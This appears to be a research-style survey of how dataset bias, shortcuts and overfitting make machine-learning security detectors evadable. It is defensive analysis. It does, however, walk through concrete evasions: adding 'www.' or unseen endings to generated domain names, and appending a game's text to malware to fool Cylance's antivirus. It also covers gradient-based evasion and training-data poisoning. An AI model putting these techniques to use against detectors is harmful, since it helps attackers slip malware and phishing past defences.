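# Dataset bias and overfitting as security weaknesses in machine-learning detectors

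## What are dataset bias and overfitting, and when do they become security weaknesses?

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the data that engineers collect for a machine-learning model and the cases the model meets in use. Overfitting happens when a model learns details of its training examples that do not recur in new data. Both problems occur wherever people use machine learning, but they carry an extra risk in detectors because attackers have a reason to look for a detector's mistakes. Detectors are trained classifiers that label a file, a network flow, a payment, a piece of code or a chatbot prompt as malicious or benign.

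*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) described the problem early for network intrusion detection, when few organisations ran machine-learning detectors on live networks. Machine learning has since become part of everyday defences, and *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) describes it as deeply integrated into antivirus programs. Research practice has been slower to change. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) found methodological faults in all thirty security papers it examined.

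### How engineers train a detector

Training starts from a collection of examples, such as several thousand programs or network flows. For each example, engineers compute measurements called features. A program's features might include its file size and the system functions it calls, while a network flow's might include its port and number of bytes. Each example also has a label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The detector is a function *f* with adjustable parameters that turns an example's features *x* into a score between 0 and 1.

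A loss function, written ℓ, measures how far a score lies from the label *y*. One common choice charges −ln *f*(*x*) for a malicious example and −ln(1 − *f*(*x*)) for a benign one, so that a malicious file with a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and the same file with a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as it can:

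(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

This average does not distinguish a feature that makes a program dangerous from one that merely accompanied dangerous programs in the collection. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the general point that a model learning to tell classes apart will use any feature sufficient to do so on the given dataset.

Engineers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. Recall is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. To estimate how the detector will perform on new cases, engineers set aside part of the data before training, usually at random, and measure performance on this held-out test set.

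### Four kinds of error

A detector's error rate varies with the group of cases it is measured on. The last column below shows the share of attacks that a hypothetical detector misses.

| Error | Cases | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | The training examples themselves | 1% |
| Same-source error | New examples that engineers gather in the same way | 3% |
| Error in use | Cases that arrive after deployment, with nobody trying to fool the detector | 12% |
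| Adversarial error | The same cases, after attackers have altered their attacks to avoid detection | 60% |

Overfitting shows up as the generalization gap, which is same-source error minus training error. Here the gap is 2 percentage points. In an extreme case, a malware detector that only recognized the exact fingerprints of the malicious files in its training set would make no training errors but miss every new malicious file. Dataset bias shows up as the difference between error in use and same-source error, which is 9 points here. Attackers add the remaining 48 points by choosing the input.

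For each malicious case *x*, let *A*(*x*) be the set containing *x* and every altered version the attacker could submit that still does its harm. For a benign case, *A*(*x*) contains only *x*. Adversarial error is the average, over the cases in use, of the detector's worst result on any version in *A*(*x*). It can never be lower than error in use, because an attacker can always leave the attack unchanged.

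A random held-out test estimates only same-source error, not anything further down the table. It will reveal a detector that has stored fingerprints of its training samples, but it cannot measure either of the two larger gaps.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate estimate of recall and the false-positive rate can mislead, because benign cases vastly outnumber attacks in most places where detectors run. Suppose a detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and meets 100 benign cases for every attack. Out of 100 attacks it catches 99. Out of the 10,000 benign cases that come with them it flags 100. Arp and colleagues use this example to show that about half of all alarms from such a detector are false. In general, if π is the share of attacks among all cases, *r* the recall and *q* the false-positive rate, then precision, the share of flagged cases that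 are malicious, is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*q*)

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign cases. Too high a proportion of attacks is therefore itself a form of dataset bias, and it makes the detector look more precise than it would be in use.

Axelsson (1999) brought the argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention to them. He assumed these frequencies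 and called them subjective, but the conclusion depends only on attacks being rare.

False alarms also help intruders. Axelsson recalled old security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the staff lax. If an operator raises a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector loses some recall, and an attacker can make an attack score as benign with fewer changes.

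### Sampling bias, wrong labels, shortcuts and leakage

Sampling bias is dataset bias that comes from how, where or when the examples were collected. For instance, Arp and colleagues examined a large public archive and found that a collection of Android apps can easily end up with most of its benign apps from Google Play and most of its malware from Chinese app markets.

Wrong labels are a separate problem. Researchers often label files using VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus scanners, and those verdicts sometimes conflict.

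A shortcut, often called a spurious correlation, is a feature that separates the classes in the training data but is not part of what makes an example malicious. If most of the attacks in a traffic dataset come from one range of IP addresses, an intrusion detector may learn that range instead of any pattern of attack. Sampling bias is a common cause of shortcuts. In the Android collection, for example, any trace of the market an app came from will help separate malware from other apps.

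Data leakage occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in use. For example, if a study shuffles several years of malware before splitting it into training and test sets, the detector trains on files that appeared later than some of the files it is tested on. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes a taxonomy that classifies leakage by where label information crosses the split: in preprocessing, in feature construction, through overlap between the two sets, or across time. If a detector is built on a language model, the model's training text may also contain the test data, which *Chasing Shadows* (2025) includes in its definition of leakage. Leakage inflates test scores but does not necessarily create a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

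Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the detector is for. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* leaves that judgment to domain knowledge, and Arp and colleagues observe that a correlation spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another. An address range with a bad record is reasonable evidence for a network operator who wants to block this week's attacks, but it is a poor sole basis for a detector.

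### Why a shortcut can leave no generalization gap

Testing on held-out data from the same source exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, because whatever put a shortcut into the training examples also put it into the test examples. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem, training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers removed the link between position and class, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes.

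A network could solve the original problem with at least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the old layout cannot show which rule it has learned. Geirhos and colleagues cite a medical case with the same structure, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

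In fake-speech detection, a security application, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) identifies the non-speech parts of recordings as the dominant shortcut in standard datasets. Simple changes to those parts badly degraded the performance of models the researchers had trained with standard methods. Combining several datasets did not remove the models' dependence on the shortcut unless the training procedure also counteracted it. Geirhos and colleagues had already warned that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because they can carry the same systematic bias as smaller ones.

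A shortcut may keep working after the detector is deployed. If attacks still come mainly from the familiar addresses, error in use also stays low, and the weakness appears only in adversarial error, when an attacker switches to other addresses.

### When a flaw becomes exploitable

An image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass may miss a cow on a beach, but the cow isn't trying to evade it. An attacker will deliberately change a feature that a detector has learned to associate with attacks if three conditions hold. The detector must rely on the feature enough that changing it alters the verdict, the attack must still work after the feature is removed or changed, and the attacker must be able to make the change with little effort.

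The address range meets all three because the detector depends on it, the same attack works from another address, and renting a server elsewhere costs little. If a detector has instead learned a quirk of the recording equipment in the laboratory where researchers captured the attacks, it will do badly on a real network, and its test score won't predict its performance there. But an attacker can't set that quirk if it is in a field that only the defender's sensor writes. Inflated scores and exploitable weaknesses often have the same cause, but finding one doesn't prove that the other exists.

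Changing a real attack is harder than changing the numbers a detector computes from it. *Against All Odds* (2020), which reports on a competition in evading malware detectors, points out that a Windows program may not run if its bytes are changed arbitrarily. The attacker also edits the file rather than the features the model uses, and changes to one do not correspond one to one with changes to the other. The paper still finds that current attacks often succeed by exploiting fairly simple weaknesses. In 2019, researchers got malware past a commercial antivirus product by appending text from a harmless program.

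*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) defines "conserved" features as those an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. In its experiments on PDF malware, simulated attacks that accounted for conserved features produced significantly more robust detectors than simulated attacks that ignored them. Arp and colleagues note that a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade than one trained to spread weight across more of them, though they add that this depends on the domain.

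Dataset bias gives attackers a second way to evade a detector, without disguising anything. If a kind of attack is missing from the training data, the detector has only learned to separate benign cases from other attacks, and it may put the new attack on either side of that boundary, depending on the attack's features. This is close to Sommer and Paxson's central argument. A learned classifier is good at finding things that resemble its earlier examples, and it does best in a closed world, where those examples cover every kind of case it will meet. Network defenders want to find previously unseen attacks in traffic that varies widely and keeps changing. Errors have serious consequences for them, and a statistically unusual flow may be innocent. Sixteen years later, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists the burden of false alarms, shifting background traffic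 and the difference between a statistical anomaly and an operational threat as obstacles to evaluating such systems.

### Three kinds of attack, and what an attacker may know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and three of its attack classes are relevant to biased or overfitted detectors.

In evasion, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. Shortcuts the detector has learned are natural targets. NIST traces early demonstrations of evasion to 2004 research on spam filters.

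In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants. This amounts to creating a dataset bias on purpose. The first poisoning attacks in NIST's account date from 2006 and targeted security systems that generated signatures for computer worms.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a given example was in the training set. According to *idSCD* (2026), such attacks exploit systematic differences in how a model behaves on training examples and unseen ones, and overfitting widens those differences. The same paper uses the spurious correlations that a dataset leaves in a model as a fingerprint to test whether the whole dataset was part of the training mixture. Bias can therefore also reveal information about training data.

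How well any of these attacks works depends partly on what the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. A common gray-box assumption, which matters especially for dataset bias, is that the attacker has data with the same distribution as the training set and knows which features the detector uses. This assumption is easy to meet when defenders train on a handful of public collections. An attacker can train a substitute detector on the same collection, look for shortcuts it has learned, and try evasions that exploit them on the real detector.

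## How does an attacker use a shortcut that a detector has learned?

To exploit a shortcut, an attacker has to learn or guess which features the detector relies on, change one without breaking the attack, and check whether the verdict has flipped. How hard this is depends mostly on how much of the detector the attacker can see.

With full access to a model, an attacker can find its influential features by computing the gradient, which gives, for each input value, the rate at which the detector's score rises as that value rises. The attacker then lowers the score in small steps,

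*x* ← *x* − α∇*f*(*x*)

where α sets the size of the step, and after each one undoes any change that would take *x* outside *A*(*x*), the set of versions that still do their harm. An attacker without the model's parameters can compute gradients on a substitute model, or do without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker of the latter kind would try nearby variants at random and keep whichever works best. People who know the field can also simply guess. Attackers who can tamper with the training data may skip the search and plant a shortcut of their own.

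Checking whether the attack worked can be the hardest part. Malware authors can install an antivirus product on their own machines and test every version of a file before they release it, but a company's network detector gives outsiders almost no feedback. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call such systems "invisible". The people being monitored may not know whether, when or why the system reacted, and any feedback may arrive late and mixed with the effects of other systems.

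### Machine-generated domain names

Malware often needs instructions from a server that its operator controls. Defenders could easily block a fixed address, so some malware uses a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of pseudo-random domain names for infected computers to look up one after another. The operator knows the algorithm and its starting value and only has to register one of these names in advance, whereas defenders would have to block them all. Most of the lookups fail because the names are unregistered, and many detectors search these failed lookups for names that look machine-generated.

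In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) examined detectors that judge each name by its characters alone. They took malicious names from DGArchive, which covers 106 algorithms, using up to 20,000 names from each. They took an equal number of benign names from failed lookups recorded on RWTH Aachen University's campus network over a month in 2017. They then divided the names into two sets of about 1.2 million each, one for training and testing detectors and the other for probing them afterwards. The best published design, a ResNet neural network, reached an accuracy of 99.86%, with a recall of 99.98% and a false-positive rate of about 0.26%. These figures are averages over four detectors, each trained on three quarters of the first set and tested on the rest.

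To see what the networks had learned, Drichel and Meyer estimated how much each character contributed to a verdict. They grouped names with similar patterns and examined the groups by hand. In some groups of benign names, the prefix "www." contributed heavily. They then added "www." to the front of every malicious name in the second set that the detectors had caught. On average across the four detectors, 434,916 of 585,907 names, or 74%, now passed as benign.

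In the training data, 3,382 benign names and 183 malicious ones began with "www.", a ratio of about 18.5 to 1. (The paper also prints percentages for these counts, but they are too small by a factor of 100, apparently because they are unconverted fractions.) A simple Bayesian model shows how such a ratio can overturn a verdict. Suppose the two classes are the same size, as they were here, and the rest of a name puts the odds that it is malicious at 9 to 1. If the prefix is independent of the other characters within each class, the model multiplies those odds by the ratio of malicious to benign names that carry it:

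9 × 183 / 3,382 ≈ 0.49

Adding the prefix lowers the probability that the name is malicious from 90% to about 33%, so a detector with a 50% threshold lets it through. This calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because the neural network does not perform it. In the simple model, a name that starts with a probability above about 95% (odds of 18.5 to 1) would still count as malicious with the prefix.

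The prefix also adds a dot and lengthens the name, and both features were associated with benign names in the training data. Benign names contained 7.12 dots on average and malicious ones 1.08, and no malicious name had more than two. Drichel and Meyer tested length by adapting the algorithm of a malware family, Qadars, whose names normally have 12 characters before the ending. They generated about 147,000 names covering every possible length and gave them to a version of the network that also identifies the algorithm behind a name. The share classified as benign jumped at lengths of 69, 133 and 197, where naming rules force an extra dot, and sometimes exceeded half. After each jump, the share fell again as the names grew, because the additional characters gave the network more evidence of the algorithm.

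An attacker can also get past the detectors by choosing the right ending, or top-level domain, for a domain name. Drichel and Meyer retrained the detectors without any names from the Mirai malware, whose algorithm uses the endings "online", "support" and "tech". The detectors then caught every Mirai name with "online" or "tech" and missed every one with "support", although the same algorithm generates the rest of the name in each case. Leaving out Mirai had removed "support" from the training data, and the researchers concluded that the detectors tended to treat unseen endings as benign. "Tech" had also disappeared, but it finishes with the letters "ch", and the ending "ch" appeared on 2,063 malicious training names and only 51 benign ones. This overlap was a coincidence, which an attacker can avoid by choosing a different ending.

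Some biases inflate test scores without helping an attacker. In the study's training data, about 7.6% of the benign domain names were invalid, for example because they had no proper ending, while every malicious name was valid. A detector can lower its false-positive rate by learning to classify invalid names as benign, but malware can't use an invalid name to reach its server. Names specific to the university's network also made the benign class easier to recognise there.

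By contrast, the prefix and the ending are easy to exploit. Whoever registers a domain picks its ending and controls everything in front of the registered name, so the malware's author needs only a small change to the algorithm. The leading detectors are open source and the malicious names are available in bulk, so an attacker with some benign names can train a substitute detector and check the result on it. Drichel and Meyer confirmed that the same biases could be exploited in two other neural-network designs, and found that removing them made detection considerably less accurate.

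The attack succeeded against research detectors that judge one domain name at a time. About a quarter of the names with the prefix still raised an alarm, and an infected computer looks up many names. An operator who counts alarms per computer might therefore notice the infection, unless it came from a malware family whose names nearly all evaded detection.

### A commercial antivirus product

The 2019 attack that used text from a harmless program targeted CylancePROTECT, which relied mainly on a neural network to judge whether Windows programs were malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, worked out what the network responded to. They switched on detailed logging in a copy of the product, which showed each file's score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). They then took the software apart, found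 the component that computed the score, and wrote a small program that called it directly. This let them test on their own computer how any change to a file affected its score.

The score depended on about 7,000 features. Changing some of them, such as the number of sections in a program, would have taken separate work for each file. Other features recorded whether particular strings, or pieces of text, appeared in the file. Strings were the obvious choice because the researchers could append them to a program without rewriting it.

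The researchers needed to know which strings would look benign. The product had a whitelist covering a few dozen families of programs, which could override the network's score. Imitating a whitelisted program closely enough looked impractical, because the comparison used thousands of features. But the researchers guessed that Cylance might have retrained the network to recognise programs on the list, one of which was a popular online game. They bought the game, extracted the text from its main program and appended it to a modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The score went from −852 to 999. Keeping only the strings that the model used reduced the added text from about 5 MB to 60 KB. Altered malware also ran undetected on virtual machines protected by the product.

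Accounts of the success rate differ. Skylight Cyber got all ten programs on a May 2019 list of the most common malware past the detector. In a wider test on 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed after the researchers appended the text several times. Tom's Hardware's *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass* rounds this to 90%, while Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) gives about 84%, apparently for a single addition. A vulnerability note, CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), puts the rate at about 85%, reports that Cylance's internal tests produced only 50%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Repeated additions account for the differences among Skylight's figures, but the gap between those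 figures and Cylance's remains unexplained.

Cylance disputed the word "universal". According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company described the problem as a way to bypass one component of the product in certain circumstances. It issued a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after the researchers went public. The patch added tampering checks to the feature extractor, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

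The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and to make similar ones harder to find, but it thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on successful attacks against neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the enterprise edition was safe, but Skylight could not verify this.

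Biased training data may not be the only cause in this case. The CERT note mentions that Cylance had made some unusual design choices to provide whitelisting, although it treats over-reliance on specific details as a common weakness of machine learning. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that the bias towards games existed because the product had been raising false positives on them, and he doubted that Cylance could remove it without losing accuracy. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, conceded that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of some when learning the attributes of good files. If Ashkenazy is right, engineers can create a shortcut themselves when they try to reduce false positives.

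### Predictive but fragile features

People can recognise shortcuts such as "www." or a game's text once someone points them out. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers also depend on predictive features that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, with changes too small for a person to notice that still cause a model to give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues attribute these errors to features that generalise well to new data but that small changes to the input can disrupt. Earlier work had tended to treat the errors as aberrations caused by statistical fluctuations in the training data or by the very large number of values in each input.

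They label the two classes *y* = +1 and *y* = −1 and define a feature as a function *g* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ greater than 0,

E[*y* · *g*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

where E denotes the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it keeps some of that agreement with the label after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ(*x*), so that for some γ greater than 0,

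E[min *y* · *g*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but an attacker can change the input so that the feature no longer does. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't discourage a classifier from relying on non-robust features.

A feature that hardly matters in ordinary data can do great damage when an attacker controls how often it appears, as the counts from the domain-name study show. Let *g* measure the absence of "www.", with malicious names as the +1 class. In a balanced set of 1.2 million names, its usefulness is only about 0.05, because roughly 0.3% of names have the prefix. If an attacker adds "www." to every malicious name and benign names stay the same, its usefulness falls to about −9.

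Ilyas and colleagues tested their argument on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that class's label. To a person, most of the resulting images had the wrong label, such as a dog marked as an aeroplane. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images got 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images right. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class, and the new classifier still scored 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the tiny alterations contained patterns that also help classify real images.

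Models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up similar fragile features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. An attacker who works from a substitute detector depends on the examples also fooling the real one.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) challenged how much the experiment proves. It found that in the random-label version, at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy could come from faint traces of robust features in the altered images. This objection applies less to the harder version, because the visible content of its images points to the wrong class.

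In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples exploit only the quirks of one model. He searched for alterations that fooled a target classifier but not ten others. These fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time. Alterations made with the standard method fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his altered images, the classifier trained on them scored 2.5% on the original test images, which suggests that the alterations contained no features worth learning. He also built a simple task that a robust rule could solve, and showed that overfitting to wrong labels was enough to make a network fragile on it.

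Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause, and that fixing such bugs would not remove the vulnerability from useful features. Later work has not settled the question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether non-robust features should be called useful, since a model should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of model weights.

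The distinction matters to an attacker who can't test against the real detector, because Nakkiran's bugs barely transferred to other models. However, all of these experiments used images. In a detector, a feature is fragile if an attacker can edit it while keeping the attack working, even if the edit is large. Adding sixty kilobytes of text changes a file substantially but takes an attacker almost no effort.

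### What real attackers do

There is little evidence that criminals compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident caused by gradient-based attacks. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest, they found simple disguises that phishers have used for decades.

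These pages show that a deployed detector has gaps, most of which came from missing training examples rather than from any demonstrated shortcut. They don't show whether attackers use gradients, because the sample included only pages near the detector's threshold and excluded any that the detector confidently called benign. Apruzzese and colleagues also concluded that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

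In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. Of the leading teams, the winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first. Research papers usually count queries, which leaves out the time people spend working out what to change.

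Deployed systems can slow an attacker down. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detector uses several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on repeated queries, and the system does not respond immediately. An attacker who finds a shortcut in one model may still fail to get a message through.

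The clearest sign that criminals have tried to use something like a shortcut came a few months after the Cylance bypass. *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (Trend Micro, 2020) describes samples of two widespread malware families, TrickBot and Emotet, containing text from news articles about the US president. In one TrickBot sample, the text filled fields that normally hold a program's name and description. Vitali Kremez, a SentinelLabs researcher who helped find the TrickBot samples, said the aim was to get past machine-learning engines that inspect files without running them. He compares the technique to the Cylance bypass in *Malware tries to trump security software with POTUS impeachment*, a forum copy of a BleepingComputer report.

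SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* reports that criminals soon switched to news about the coronavirus, and that nobody knew how well the tactic worked overall. The samples show that attackers added harmless text, and a researcher explained why, but they do not show that a detector had learned to trust that text, so the attackers may have been guessing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with network intrusion detectors, repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It describes the most practical attacks as blind changes that require neither knowledge of the model nor any queries. Researchers have evaded detectors trained on UNSW-NB15, a public traffic dataset, with similarly simple changes. Adding "www." doesn't require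 gradients either, so the lack of evidence for gradient-based attacks doesn't mean that detectors that rely on shortcuts are safe.

Cost may partly explain which attacks criminals choose. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks without telltale marks, and that plenty of more common attacks already got past detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly concludes that many attacks on models are too unlikely, or too easy to stop by other means, to justify the cost of a robust model. That reasoning is weaker for a shortcut like the one in Cylance's product, because once the researchers had found the text, anyone could reuse it on almost any malicious file.

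Evidence from 2025 and 2026 confirms that attacks get past deployed defences but provides little information about learned shortcuts. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten months of phishing messages reported by users at five companies. The study included only messages that had evaded every security layer in place, so it can't give an evasion rate. The messages may also have got through for many reasons other than a shortcut in a model.

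In March 2026 IRONSCALES's *Best of the Worst* described attackers sending phishing emails through legitimate services, such as Amazon's email platform, to benefit from the services' good reputation. If a filter had learned the shortcut of trusting any mail from those services, an attacker could exploit it just by renting an account. But a hand-written rule that trusted the same senders would fail in the same way. IRONSCALES is also a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem.

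## What do intrusion detectors learn from their training traffic?

Most public traffic for training network intrusion detectors comes from staged attacks. Researchers connect some machines, run scripts that imitate office work, attack a few machines with well-known tools, and record the traffic. A detector trained on the recording learns whatever separates the attacks from the office work. That includes the attacks' behaviour, but also which web page the researchers attacked, which operating system the target ran, and what day they made the recording.

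### Where the traffic comes from

Companies seldom release recordings of their network traffic, because packets contain addresses, messages and other confidential material. Anonymising a recording can remove content that a detector needs to inspect. Real traffic is also hard to label, because experts may disagree about how to classify a connection, and a recording that looks clean may contain an unnoticed attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, surveyed 89 public datasets and found that only 17% took all their benign traffic from real networks. Another 71% relied entirely on emulation, in which somebody generates real packets for the dataset and sends them across a real or virtual network.

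The practice dates from 1998, when the US defence research agency DARPA recorded traffic on an imitation of an Air Force base's network. Researchers used datasets derived from that recording for two decades despite their well-documented faults. Goldschmidt and Chudá also examined 45 papers that leading security conferences published between 2020 and 2023. Many used private data. The most popular public dataset was CIC-IDS2017, which appeared in 29% of the papers. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days on a network of 14 machines.

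Most detectors in this research use summaries of traffic rather than the packets themselves. A program groups packets that share the same two IP addresses, two port numbers and transport protocol, which is usually TCP or UDP. Each group is called a flow, and the program reduces it to a row of statistics such as its duration, the number of packets in each direction and their average size. CICFlowMeter, which produced the flow records in CIC-IDS2017, computes about 80 of these statistics. Flow records take up little space, and a program can compute them even if the traffic is encrypted. But they contain only numbers and a label such as "DoS", so a researcher can't tell from them which page the attacker requested or whether the server answered.

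### Six warning signs

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024), Flood, Engelen and colleagues audited seven widely cited datasets for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS), containing more than 65 types of attack. For each type, they grouped flows with similar byte counts and the same destination port, then checked an example from each group against the original packet recording to see what had happened. They describe six "smells", a term borrowed from software engineering for signs of a possible design fault.

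| Warning sign | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | An attack type consists of nearly the same exchange, repeated | A basic scan for open ports makes up 97.8% of the malicious flows in one recording of the CTU-13 dataset |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to how the attack works separates it from benign traffic | In UNSW-NB15, a field in the packets gives away the target's operating system |
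| Unclear ground truth | The attack label covers background traffic for no stated reason | The "Generic" attack class in UNSW-NB15 consists mostly of domain-name lookups |
| Traffic collapse | A configuration mistake makes the attack fail, so every attempt looks alike | In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the attacker guesses passwords at a closed port |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look different | Machines resent over 34% of TCP packets in Bot-IoT, when 3% is normally the upper limit |
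| Wrong labels | The label contradicts what the flow does | In CTU-13, operating-system updates carry an adware label |

To measure the second sign automatically, Flood and colleagues gave a classifier one feature at a time and recorded its best score for each type of attack. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and scored it by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

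On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the larger successor to CIC-IDS2017, a single feature gave an F1 of at least 0.99 for 10 of the 14 attack types. F1 is close to 1 only if both precision and recall are high.

A single feature can be a legitimate sign of an attack, since a flood of traffic involves unusual volumes, but the researchers found few links between the features that best identified attacks and the way those attacks worked. For example, one feature records how much data the sender's machine offers to receive at the start of a connection. It identified a denial-of-service tool called Hulk almost perfectly in the 2018 dataset. In the 2017 dataset, which contains the same attack, a random forest using that feature classified no Hulk flows correctly.

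The team also ran the four measures that don't depend on network data on a collection of mostly real datasets from other fields. The measures produced warnings about three times as often on the intrusion datasets as on the others. They are only rough guides. For instance, a rule that flags traffic to ports used by background services had a false-positive rate of about 20% on CTU-13, where some of that traffic was malicious. The researchers also made some subjective judgments and did not check their findings with the datasets' creators.

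### What high scores on CIC-IDS2017 measure

LUCID is a neural network for detecting distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines overload a server. It takes ten measurements from each of the first packets in a flow, or 100 values for ten packets. Flood and colleagues compared it on CIC-IDS2017 with a random forest that used only three features: total TCP size, total packet size and flow duration. Both were 99.7% accurate. Most of the errors were on connections that had failed to open, and once the researchers removed these, the random forest made no errors.

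The task was easy because every denial-of-service attack in the dataset requested the same page, the Apache web server's default. The server sent back within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows and in none of the benign ones. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the size of that page.

This result shows that the test could not justify LUCID's complexity, but it doesn't show that LUCID relies on page size or that anyone can evade it. Flood and colleagues say they cannot judge how well LUCID would work in more realistic conditions, where a complex design might be worthwhile.

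The botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017 is just as repetitive. A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from an attacker. Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, searched the dataset's flows for three consecutive packets with lengths of 60, 182 and 60. This search needs no machine learning, yet it caught 88.57% of the botnet traffic with a precision of 93.34%, for an F1 of about 0.91.

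The pattern may be a real trace of the bot in the recording, and a defender looking for that bot could reasonably search for it. But learning this pattern teaches a detector nothing about other bots. Yan and colleagues note that a single lost packet would break the sequence. The bot's author could presumably also break it by padding a message, although the researchers did not test evasion.

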